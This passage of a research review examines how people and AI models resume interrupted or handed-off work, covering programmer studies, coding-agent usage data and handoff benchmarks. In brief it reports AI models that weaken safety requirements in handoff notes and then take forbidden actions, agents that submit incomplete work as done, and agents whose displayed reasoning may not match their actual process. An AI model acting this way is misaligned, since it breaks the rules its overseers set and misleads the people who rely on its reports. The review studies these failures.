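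Further experiments support the claim that a cue has to be present both before and after the break. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, found that people resumed the disc puzzle faster when they had time to prepare, but changing the visual cues after the interruption made it harder to recall their next move.

These warnings come before a person leaves a task, whereas a takeover request comes before a driver resumes one. The closest equivalent in automation is when a person hands a task to the machine. What they notice and rehearse at that point could affect how fast they recover later, and a designer who considers only the handback would miss this.

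### Ten thousand programming sessions

Extending the curve fitted by Monk and colleagues to an hour's absence gives a resumption lag of about 2.6 seconds. They draw no conclusions beyond one minute, though, and programmers seem to need far longer. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed almost 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers, 12 at one industrial site and the rest volunteers. A new session began when a programmer returned to the programming software after at least 15 minutes without using it. The researchers measured the edit lag, the time from the start of the session to the first change in the code.

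In the 5,175 sessions that included a change, the programmer made one within a minute 10 percent of the time and took more than half an hour about 30 percent of the time. Almost a third of all sessions longer than a minute included no change. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* reduces the findings to the statement that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing again. People often repeat such figures, which leave out how widely the times varied.

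The edit lag also measures something different from the resumption lag. If a programmer opens a file three seconds after sitting down, the resumption lag ends there by the laboratory definition, but the edit lag continues while she reads. Reading is part of programming, and a programmer can need an hour to find a bug before changing any code. The recordings also don't show whether a programmer is resuming a task or starting a new one, which is why Parnin and Rugaber call their figures an upper bound. Some of the breaks may not have been interruptions, since a programmer looking for examples on the web would appear to be absent.

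The programmers' first actions are more informative than how long they took. At the industrial site, they resumed editing without first looking at another part of the program in only 7.5 percent of sessions. In 17 percent, their first change was in the method (a named block of code) they had last edited, though in more than half of these cases they looked elsewhere first. In the remaining 83 percent, they made their first change somewhere new. They typically visited between two and 12 methods or classes before changing anything, with an average of seven.

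| Time to first edit | First edit in the method last edited | Other places visited first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
| Longer | 8% | 19% |

Parnin and Rugaber describe the place of the last edit as a very effective cue when it applies, because 35 percent of the sessions that resumed there did so within a minute, compared with 10 percent of all sessions. But the 10 percent includes the volunteers, who used different software. Comparing only sessions from the industrial site is fairer and shows a smaller difference, 35 percent against 16 percent. A programmer who stopped in the middle of an easy change would also return to the same place and finish quickly, whether or not the place reminded her of anything.

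All this looking around suggests that programmers rebuild their understanding from the code as well as recalling it. In *On reconstruction of task context after interruption* (2010), Dario Salvucci similarly objected that the field's theories had treated resumption almost exclusively as a matter of memory, according to the abstract in Sciweavers' *task resumption* listing. The two views are compatible, since a programmer may recall within seconds that she was fixing the date format and then need ten minutes of reading to recover how the program handles dates. The laboratory tasks were simple enough that they rarely required the second step.

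Parnin and Rugaber cite evidence that people have less to recall when they resume a task if they stopped just after finishing a subtask. They suspect that many programmers stop at such points, which would explain why programmers so often resume somewhere new.

It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) describes a study of 4,910 recorded tasks by 17 professional developers, in which voluntary switches harmed the interrupted task more than interruptions by other people did. Most of the 132 developers also surveyed believed the opposite. The result seems to conflict with the finding that Army aviators had better comprehension when they controlled their own switches. But developers often drop a task because they are stuck or bored, so the task's difficulty may have caused both the interruption and the poor performance afterwards.

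When a task can wait, the person who left it may never return to it. Parnin and Rugaber cite a workplace study in which people never went back to 40 percent of their interrupted tasks. A driver may take over from the automation too late, but can't forget that the car needs steering.

### Notes, histories and replays

DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that they rely heavily on notes in several media. Parnin and Rugaber describe earlier research in which written notes helped people recall an interrupted task, but people who wrote them remembered less of its context than people who made a mental note. A line such as "fix date format next" may remind the programmer of the next step but not of what was wrong with the format.

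Hardly any programmers keep more formal records. The software that many of the programmers used could store a task list with subtasks, but of the 11,206 people who opened the list in November 2008, only 22 created a subtask. An aid that depends on programmers recording every small step will usually have nothing to show them when they return.

Software can record some of this automatically. One kind of tool shows only the files and methods that belong to the current task. Some evidence suggests that it reduces searching, but Parnin and Rugaber found little evidence on whether it helps people resume work. In another study, people used either screenshots of their work or a list of the files they had visited to identify when they had finished a recent task or put it aside. They preferred the screenshots, but the results were inconclusive, and no one had to resume the work.

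A change history shows which lines the programmer altered, yet the volunteers consulted it before their first edit in only 4 percent of sessions. They started more slowly in those sessions, perhaps because people turn to the history when they are already confused. Parnin and Rugaber point out that programmers had to retrieve the changes by hand, and propose tools that would highlight the differences since the last session, summarise them, or replay the work as a series of screenshots. In *Supporting interrupted programming tasks with memory-based aids*, Parnin later complained that no programming tool accounted for the brain's structure and limits.

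A replay can show that the programmer opened a file, read it for two minutes and closed it again, but no improvement to the software would let it show that she had found the file irrelevant, unless she wrote that down. Parnin and Rugaber therefore also suggest quick sketches of steps and objectives, which would preserve the plan, although the programmer would again have to make them herself.

### When someone else began the work

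All these people had once known the plan they were trying to recover. Someone who takes over a colleague's unfinished code, or gets half-finished work back from an AI agent, may never have known it. In Altmann and Trafton's account, a cue works by reviving a link that the person formed before the break. The newcomer has formed no such link, so the cursor's position or a familiar error message doesn't remind them of anything, and rehearsal can't help them either.

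A note that is enough for its author can therefore be useless to a successor. "Continue with the parser" reminds the author what she meant to do next. Her successor needs to know what is wrong with the parser, what the author has already tried and why she gave it up, so a handoff note has to include that information.

Parnin and Rugaber cite observations of developers at Microsoft which suggest that the code often lacks that information. Developers commonly could not finish a task because a colleague who knew something essential was busy. The observers were not studying handovers of half-finished work, so this does not show how much longer a newcomer takes. The edit lags do not provide an upper bound for a newcomer either, because Parnin and Rugaber measured only programmers returning to their own work, and they distinguish between understanding a program again and exploring a new one.

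A newcomer may have one advantage over a programmer returning after a week. The returning programmer may still be thinking about an old plan, like the students in Kaber and Endsley's simulation, and carry on with an approach that a newcomer would question.

But the fresh reader may also question the wrong things. Programmers may leave an error in unfinished code on purpose, to remind themselves where to continue. Parnin and Rugaber could not tell from their recordings which errors were reminders and which the programmer had been unable to fix. A colleague who opens the code the next morning can't tell either, and may spend an hour fixing an error that the programmer left as a reminder.

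## AI agents that return unfinished work

When an AI agent stops halfway through a task, its user has to work out what happened from the changed files, errors and sometimes a summary that it leaves. By contrast, a programmer who leaves a deliberate error in her code can explain it if a colleague asks. The agent's user chose the goal but did none of the work, so their position is somewhere between that of a programmer returning to her own code and that of a newcomer who has never seen it.

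### How control comes back

Agents return control when they need an answer, fail, run out of budget or reach a step they are not allowed to carry out alone. Users can also interrupt them. An agent that asks a question usually hands back one decision and continues once it has the answer, while an agent that fails can hand back the whole task.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often stops to ask for something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons work stopped, based on 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions.

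| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude Code | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Claude Code | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Claude Code | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Claude Code | To get approval before acting | 11% |
| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
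| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| User | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| User | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic's language model, Claude, did the sorting, and the list leaves out less common reasons.

When an agent stops to ask the user a question, the user has that question, the conversation so far and the project files as the agent left them. They can supply a password without understanding the rest of the work. To choose between two designs, they need to know the code much better, and they may not have opened the code the agent has been reading.

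By default, Claude Code prompts the user to approve each action. The programmer Simon Willison prefers an automatic mode because he thinks people get tired of confirming actions, and that clicking OK every few steps does not make them safer.

Browser agents hand over a web page instead of a code base. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems, including OpenAI's Operator. A user who took over from Operator got direct control of its browser environment and received the page as the agent had left it, perhaps with a form half filled in. On sensitive pages such as banking sites and email, Operator and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent entered a watch mode, in which the user had to supervise and the agent stopped taking its regular screenshots. This protects private information but leaves a gap in the visual record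 at a step where a mistake could have serious consequences. These details date from 2025, and such products change quickly.

Feng and colleagues also point out that a user may interrupt an agent in the middle of an action. The designer has to decide whether the agent stops immediately or finishes the step, and how the user can undo what it has just done. Someone who interrupts an agent while it is submitting an order may not be able to tell from the page whether the order went through.

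An agent that fails may not clearly return control, whereas a car sounds a tone when it needs the driver's help. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts on agents that operate a computer described their work. Agents running in the background gave few signs of progress, so people often checked on them long after the agents had got stuck or finished. They then had to scroll through logs or chat histories to find out what had happened.

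Telling a failed agent to carry on is easy but is rarely enough. *PAUSE* (2026) restored 223 failed coding runs to a point before the first change to the source code and let them continue with the rest of their budget. Nine of them (4 percent) then succeeded.

An agent can run out of budget even when nothing has gone wrong. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a design agent that plans, acts and checks its result for at most ten cycles per request. A large request can therefore come back unfinished, and the user has to work out which parts the agent never reached.

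### How often agents stop and users step in

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. Someone who gave the agent 50 instructions a day would have a turn that long about once a month.

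A user who takes back a task after 45 seconds has been away from it for about as long as the students whom Monk and colleagues interrupted, and may well have watched the agent the whole time. After 45 minutes, the user has probably done other work, and the agent may have changed many files.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rises to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

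Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively and step in when something goes wrong. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate counts only the problems that users noticed or suspected. Unlike the experiments on complacency, the usage data include no count of missed problems.

In 14 percent of interruptions, users took over because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt in 9 percent of turns, so if the same share holds for them, they take over for these reasons in about 1.3 percent of turns. These users chose to take over and presumably felt ready to continue. The data do not show how often users had to finish a task because the agent could not.

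Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so its questions come most often when the user has the most to catch up on. People also seem to be less involved in complex work while it is under way. In records from Anthropic's service for developers, which cover many other agents, a person had some part in 87 percent of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

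At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session with an AI agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These changes are good for productivity, but users who intervene less often have fewer chances to learn the state of the work. Bainbridge had the same concern about reliable automation in general.

### Designers who could work beside the agent

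Son and colleagues studied what people do when they can see an agent's unfinished work and change it at any time. They first watched ten professional designers use an agent that built web pages step by step in Figma, a design program. The agent could not tell its own changes from the designer's, so it sometimes reversed the designer's edits. Designers whose edits were reversed stopped intervening. The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which records who changed what and revises its plan if the user's edits conflict with it.

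Twelve designers with an average of 4.2 years' experience used CLEO for two tasks, lasting 30 and 40 minutes. On the second day of the study, they watched recordings of their work and explained what they had done. Their explanations may include reasons they did not have at the time. The data on their actions come from logs of 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
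|---|---|
| Watched it | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design alongside it | 33.7% |
| Gave it new instructions or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

A turn could include several of these. In every turn, designers watched the agent, left it alone, or did both, so the first two rows imply that they did both in about 40 percent of turns. They typically left the agent alone while their own work mattered more, and looked back at it when that work mattered less.

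Designers who took over part of the work usually did so without stopping the agent. Some completed a subtask it had not reached yet. Others copied its unfinished design and developed the copy themselves while the agent continued with the original.

Designers stepped in for several reasons besides faults in the agent's work. Poor quality prompted them to act in 15.3 percent of turns and a misread request in 10.6 percent. They also wanted to see or use a result early (14.5 percent), thought of a new task for the agent (15.3 percent), felt ready to refine details (9.8 percent) or got a new idea from the unfinished design (4.3 percent). Adjusting the spacing between two elements by hand was easier than describing the change.

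The designers' next step depended on how busy they were and what they expected of the agent. Those with no other work tended to edit directly, while those with work of their own gave spoken instructions. Designers stopped the agent when they thought it could not do the task or did not know how else to intervene. Some saw a problem and left it because they were busy and correcting the agent seemed a burden.

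Designers always watched the agent before they intervened, so they knew the state of the work when they took over, unlike a driver who has been reading a phone. Son and colleagues did not measure how quickly designers became effective after taking over, or whether their designs were better for it. The study had 12 participants, so its percentages are rough. Designers stopped CLEO in 7.1 percent of turns, which looks similar to the interruption rate in Claude Code, but they could also redirect CLEO without stopping it.

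### One model continues another's work

Users of coding agents can switch to another language model in the middle of a task, for example when a cheap one is doing poorly. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) tested how well the second model continues the work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, with tests that check whether a repair works. It paired Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus and Sol are the stronger and more expensive models.

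One model worked up to one of seven preset steps, and the other finished the task. These switch points fell between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps the first model usually took. The second model always received the files as the first had left them. Depending on the condition, it also received the full record of messages, commands and results, a summary by either model, or only a fixed message that a previous agent had worked on the task.

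The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| What the second model received | Claude, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, weaker to stronger | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch: weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| No switch: stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
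| Files and full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Files and first model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Files and second model's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Each column covers only tasks that the first model had not finished at the switch, so the results for a model working alone differ between columns.

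Ganz and colleagues express the result as the share of the gap between the two models that the switch recovered:

quality recovered = (pass rate after the switch − weaker model's pass rate) ÷ (stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate)

Both stronger models did better with only the files than with the full record of what the weaker model had tried. With only the files, the stronger GPT model recovered 84 percent of the gap between 58.7 and 83.7, calculated as (79.7 − 58.7) ÷ (83.7 − 58.7). With the full record, it recovered 36 percent. The stronger Claude model recovered 64 percent with only the files and 47 percent with the full record.

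The effect reversed when the stronger model went first. The weaker Claude model recovered 50 percent of the gap with the full record and 28 percent without it. The weaker GPT model recovered 79 percent with the record and 53 percent without it. Ganz and colleagues conclude that the record helps when the first model is stronger than its successor and hurts when it is weaker.

It is less clear why the weak model's record does harm. Length can't be the whole reason, because a short summary should then have helped the stronger GPT model almost as much as dropping the record, but with either summary the stronger model recovered only 40 percent of the gap. Something in the account seems to have misled it, even when it had written the summary itself. The full record also didn't say that another model had produced it, whereas the other versions mentioned a previous agent. This omission may have made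 the stronger model less critical of the record, though the summaries included the notice and still helped little.

For the Claude pair, discarding all the work and restarting with the stronger model would have solved 79.2 percent of the tasks at an average cost of $0.90, including the abandoned work. Continuing from the full record solved 69.2 percent at $1.61. For the GPT pair, restarting would have solved 83.7 percent at $0.51, while continuing solved 67.5 percent at $0.36. The researchers calculated the restart figures from runs they already had.

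A restart also solved more tasks than continuing with only the files, by 6.8 percentage points for Claude and 4.0 for GPT, so the unfinished edits may mislead the next agent even without a description of them. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes a similar pattern, which it calls acceptance bias. Agents that inherited faulty partial work used it to define what remained to be done, and none discarded it and started again. One agent inspected the inherited changes, ran tests that all passed, and submitted the work after 43 steps without changing a file, even though the task required a change to a file that the first agent had never touched.

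The penalty depends on the kind of task. In a web research test, the stronger GPT model closed almost 96 percent of the gap with the full record. Even there, inheriting about 23 search steps saved it only three of the 33 steps it would have needed from scratch.

Most of these figures don't carry over to people. A model has to process the record again at each step, so each of the stronger Claude model's steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full record as with the first model's summary. A person reads a log once, or skims it. Restarting with a model costs less than a dollar, but restarting could take a person a day.

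Two of the mechanisms probably apply to people. First, a successor without an account of the earlier work has to find things out again. Without the stronger model's record, the weaker Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, and the weaker GPT model took twice as many. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes how to measure this rediscovery by keeping the files and the successor the same and changing only what the successor learns about the earlier work. Second, a wrong account can mislead a capable reader, as the false diagnoses did in the life-support experiment. It is not known whether an agent's record misleads people more easily than it misleads a stronger model.

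### Requirements that turn into suggestions

A handoff note can also mention every important fact without making clear what the reader must not do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks. In one, somebody wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security reviewers have not approved it.

First, a reviewer model with all the information correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 cases. A writer model then produced a handoff note under one of several conditions. Finally, an executor model chose an action based on the note and the task description, without seeing the full policy.

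| What happened to the requirement in the note | Cases | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note stated it directly | 120 | 0% | 0% |
| The writer left the approval for the next agent to settle | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| The writer cited a similar earlier case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| The writer shortened the note over several stages | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
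| The writer shortened it but kept a fixed structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| The writer fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| The writer repeatedly described the risk as low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The writer often mentioned the missing approval in the note. In the vendor example, the writer called the approval a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that it was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

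Shortening a note over several stages damaged almost all the requirements but led to a forbidden action in only about a third of cases. A harmless outcome therefore did not mean that the note was sound, and the next reader of the same note might take a forbidden action.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged notes by adding four items: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the reader may do instead. Two kinds of executor read each note. After the repair, they recognised the obstacle in 99.2 percent of cases, up from 6.2 percent, and never chose the forbidden action, down from 85.2 percent. The explicit instruction to stop mattered most. Without it, executors recognised the obstacle in only 40.6 percent of cases and chose the forbidden action in 7 percent. They never chose the forbidden action when any one of the other three items was missing.

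Telling the executor to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6 percent. But the notes stayed as damaged as before, so the check protected only the executor that received the instruction.

The researchers created conditions likely to weaken the requirements, so the rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary work. Milder conditions did less harm in a separate comparison. A light summary weakened the requirement in 12 of 48 cases and led to no forbidden actions, while a handoff the researchers called "normal" weakened it in all 48 and led to a forbidden action in 26.

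The executor's instructions also limit how far the result applies to people. It was told to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, so once a requirement had become a caveat, its instructions called for going ahead. A person might remember the company's rules, open the original request or ask a colleague, but might also be in a hurry and believe the note. A human reader would receive the same note with the same information missing, but the executor's rate of forbidden actions doesn't carry over to people.

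When an agent returns an unfinished task, users will probably remember the restrictions they set themselves, such as not contacting customers. If the agent discovered a restriction while working, such as not changing a file that another team's program depends on, the user has no instruction to remember, and the agent's handoff note may be their only warning.

A receiving model may repeat a completed step even when the record is clear. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) examined 114 continuations in which the record stated that an address update was complete. Two of the receiving models repeated the update, both on the same task. Repeating an address update is harmless, but the same mistake with a payment would send the money twice.

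Recognising an error is also different from repairing it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents took over computer tasks that contained an earlier mistake. Training improved their awareness of the mistake more consistently than their ability to complete the task. People may show a similar gap, since a user can see that a total is wrong without knowing which of forty steps caused it.

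A computer's log and a person's written report omit different information. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had people stop partway through a task and write a report for a successor. The researchers then combined each report with the computer's log, for a total of 13 pairs. The combined version preserved more useful information about the state of the task than either source alone, and contained much less misinformation than a summary a language model wrote directly from both.

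The reports written by people also contained advice on strategy, which the log could not provide. An agent can also explain its reasons, but Feng and colleagues note that the reasoning it displays may not match the process that produced its actions. Nobody took over the tasks, so the benefit of the combined reports is an estimate of how much searching they would save.

### People who pick up an agent's task

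A search found no experiments that measured people completing an agent's unfinished task. The closest is the evaluation of Sidekick, a prototype that shows an agent's state in a small window. In the evaluation, 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. Sidekick's window turns from green to yellow, orange and red as errors accumulate, and Sidekick pauses the agent after nine errors in a row. When the user returns, it replays what the agent has done, with a spoken summary and highlighted screenshots.

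People performed better across the two tasks with Sidekick than when they worked alone or received text updates in a chat or small window, but the gain came from the spreadsheet task. Chang and colleagues report that users noticed problems in time to intervene and that the summaries helped reduce errors.

This is evidence that how an agent reports its work matters, as the display did in the Navy's targeting experiment. It doesn't show how much the summary helped people resume, because Sidekick also gave them coloured warnings. Those could have brought users back sooner, when they had less to catch up on even without a replay. The comparison with people working alone measured only the total work done, so a slow or confused first minute after a handback might not show up.

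Observational studies of programmers use more realistic tasks but have no comparison group working by hand. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) followed developers who sent an agent 269 prompts while working on 33 software problems. The researchers recorded when developers stopped the agent or edited its code themselves. They also had a category for accepting a change without understanding it, intending to check it later. A developer who does this postpones catching up, but would appear to start quickly if researchers measured only the time to the first action.

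*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks users what they would do to recover from an agent's failure and continue their work. Their answers can show which problems they find troublesome, but people's estimates of their own recovery can't replace measurements of how long it takes.

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) tests a second program that monitors an agent and passes the task to a person, with an explanation, if the agent keeps repeating the same action or takes too long. The success rate rose from 388 of 512 runs to 432 of 517, but handoffs explain almost none of the improvement, because only three runs ended in a handoff and only one of those succeeded. All 517 runs together took 0.06 seconds, too short for a person to have read the explanation, let alone finished the task.

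## What the findings predict for a half-finished task returned by an agent

Without experiments on people who finish an agent's half-done work, predictions have to draw on studies done in cockpits, cars, laboratories and offices. Several researchers have already applied these findings to generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images, such as chatbots and coding agents).

### Who has applied the older findings, and who doubts them

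Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that Bainbridge's warnings hold for AI and adds five difficulties specific to it, some of which apply directly to handbacks. People struggle to predict a system that learned its behaviour from data, especially if that behaviour keeps changing. They also often fail to notice that they have lost track of a situation, so they don't know when to look more closely. In a study she cites, 46 percent of Tesla drivers believed the car's automation improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent.

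Fluent language makes this worse because it hides the cues people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether anything contradicts it. An agent's note that the tests pass reads the same whether the agent ran them a minute ago, before its last change or not at all.

Endsley wants systems to hand over control in a way that allows for people's need to rebuild their awareness. Her remark that AI is "still not that intelligent" described the chatbots of early 2023 and is now dated, but her argument about handbacks doesn't depend on it. If she is right, people will have to take back control less often as agents improve, but will find it harder when they do.

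*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) uses the older research to explain why generative AI sometimes makes people less productive. Users spend their time judging output instead of producing it, their usual order of work breaks down, suggestions interrupt them, and easy tasks get easier while hard ones get harder. Much of the evidence comes from programmers using GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested code as they typed. In one study, Copilot users failed to complete their tasks more often than users of ordinary autocomplete, and said they had no intuition about where a bug might be in code they had not written. These users still wrote part of the program themselves, so someone who gets twenty changed files back from an agent may have even less idea where to look.

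In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Sellen and Horvitz also draw on aviation to warn of reduced vigilance and fading skills.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026) poses the main challenge to these comparisons. Researchers established the classic effects of automation in trained operators with well-defined jobs, the paper points out, whereas generative AI produces complete results for untrained people on any subject. The paper leaves open whether the old effects persist, grow or change under these conditions. Someone who asks an agent for a statistical analysis they could never have done has no manual performance to return to. The predictions below therefore apply only to people who could have done the task themselves.

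The findings may also concern a fairly rare event. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who worked with AI agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, they took over the work in only 0.7 percent and edited part of it in 3.2 percent. In about 70 percent, they gave the agent more information, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. People may forget small takeovers, but these figures suggest that most returned tasks need a decision from the user, after which the agent carries on.

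### The first decisions after a return are the worst

The findings predict that users will be slower and make more mistakes in their first few decisions after an agent returns a task than in later ones. In the Navy's targeting task, people were clearly slower on their first decision than on their seventh with two of the four interfaces. Interrupted students kept speeding up over their first ten responses, and motorway drivers needed more than half a minute to steady their steering.

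The pattern may be different when the task can wait. A user can read for ten minutes before deciding anything, so the first decision comes late instead of being a bad one. But many users don't read carefully. Simkute and colleagues describe programmers who skimmed generated code for familiar keywords and structures. A user who does this may start quickly and build on a mistake they missed.

In most interruption experiments, the task did not change while the person was away. *Omo* (2026), which presents a tool for returning to agents' work, points out that an agent keeps changing the work during the user's absence. Even an accurate memory of the project from an hour ago can then mislead the user about its current state. *Omo* therefore separates keeping an agent running from helping its user recover the goal, the relevant changes and a sensible next step.

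A slow start is the safest of the six predictions, because slow starts appear in such different tasks. It is less certain that early decisions will also contain more errors. The prediction would be wrong if people's first decisions after a return were as fast and accurate as their later ones, and as the decisions of people who had done the whole task by hand. The decisions compared must be equally difficult, because an agent often stops at the hardest point.

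### The cost rises with the share of decisions the agent took

A user who left the choice of database, file layout and error handling to the agent should take longer to resume the task, and make more mistakes, than one who made those choices while the agent wrote the code. This should hold even if both users receive identical files.

The amount of text the agent produced is a poor measure of how many decisions the person has to catch up on. Renaming a function in 200 files takes one decision, while 30 lines that define how a program stores its data can contain a dozen. The number of approvals is a poor measure too, because a person can click OK without considering the alternatives.

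Support for the prediction is mixed. In the 2014 meta-analysis, return-to-manual performance fell as the degree of automation rose, but the result was weak, and the students with coloured boxes showed no steady trend. Simkute and colleagues cite a study in which copywriters produced worse advertisements when AI wrote most of the text than when it only commented on theirs. The writers had stayed close to the AI's version. Their task resembled finishing someone else's draft, though nobody handed control back. Mitchell and colleagues quote a description of developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which fits the prediction but is not a measurement.

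Moderate confidence in this prediction seems right. It would be wrong if people who had made the main choices themselves finished identical work no faster or better than people whose agent had made those choices. The prediction doesn't imply that users should keep more decisions for themselves, because an agent that decides more may also leave them less to do.

### Unannounced returns cost more

Telling users that an agent has stopped almost certainly reduces the time the task sits idle, since users of background agents describe finding them stuck long after they had stopped. Notice also lets people prepare, but the evidence that this helps is weaker. A warning helped interrupted workers resume faster at first, though not detectably after practice, and drivers took over slightly sooner when they could predict the request.

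When a task can wait, users can still prepare after the agent returns it, so advance notice may do little to improve the quality of their work. An explanation of why the agent returned the task is probably more valuable. The crew of flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they received no message about the blocked probes. Xu advises designers to announce a handoff, explain it and pass on everything the agent has tried. The advice is sensible, but no experiment has tested it with users of agents.

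An agent that reports an unfinished task as complete gives the least notice, because the user doesn't know there is anything to take over. A false diagnosis misled many of the students in the life-support study, and a confident report that the task is done could mislead users in the same way.

Researchers testing the second benefit should start timing when the user opens the task. If people without notice then work as fast and as accurately as people with it, notice only prevents idle time. That result would refute the stronger version of the prediction, which is held with low confidence.

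### Frequent returns keep people informed but take effort

A user who sees the work every ten minutes should know it better than one who sees it after two hours, but should also find the task more tiring. The pilots with the 15-second cycle tracked best and tended to report the most effort. Short manual periods also made people better at noticing what the automation had missed.

The closest evidence on agents comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). In preliminary sessions, eight people reviewed the work of agents that booked travel, edited images and processed invoices. When something was wrong, they usually went through the record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The paper turns this sequence into a model that calculates when the agent should stop for a check. In the main experiment, 48 people used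 both the intermediate checks scheduled by the model and a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced average completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

This result supports some returns over none, but it doesn't show that people understood the work better, because an early check also stops an error from spoiling later steps. That would save time even if the user forgot everything between checks. The result also doesn't support a check after every step, which one person in the preliminary sessions thought would be worse than doing the task by hand.

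The timing of handovers matters as well as their number. Simkute and colleagues cite research in which people handled interruptions better between subtasks. An agent that stops after completing a section should therefore be easier to take over from than one that stops halfway through.

The prediction about effort deserves more confidence than the one about awareness. The awareness prediction would be wrong if people who had received the work several times could answer no more questions about its state than people who had received it once. This might well happen if the agent returns the work only to ask for permission.

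### The best format depends on the decision

No single handoff note is likely to suit every user. Someone who has to send an invoice needs only one line on whether the agent has already sent it, but someone deciding whether to keep the agent's design needs to know the reasons for it and the alternatives the agent rejected.

The Navy's experiment supports this, because a table worked better for simple confirmations and a graphical display for classifications. Bishop and colleagues describe a similar division in handovers between people. Hospitals use a format called SBAR to convey an interpretation of the patient's condition, while air traffic controllers use PRAWNS to pass on separate facts, such as the runway in use and the air pressure. Controllers know enough to interpret these facts themselves, but an agent's user may not.

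*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed completed runs that contained errors. They understood the runs better and found more of the errors with an editable diagram of the agent's steps than with only the prompt. On a related follow-up task, however, they were not significantly faster or more successful when adapting the diagram than when adapting the earlier prompt.

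*Handoff Debt* interrupted a coding model at 181 points and had three models continue from the same files. Giving them any account of the earlier work reduced the median number of steps by 20 to 59 percent. The full record reduced it most and led to the most solved tasks with all three models. This suggests that the full record is the best format for a model, but a person who has to take the next step immediately can't use it the same way. It added roughly 80,000 characters to the prompt, which would take a person nearly an hour to read, while a summary or structured note added fewer than 3,000.

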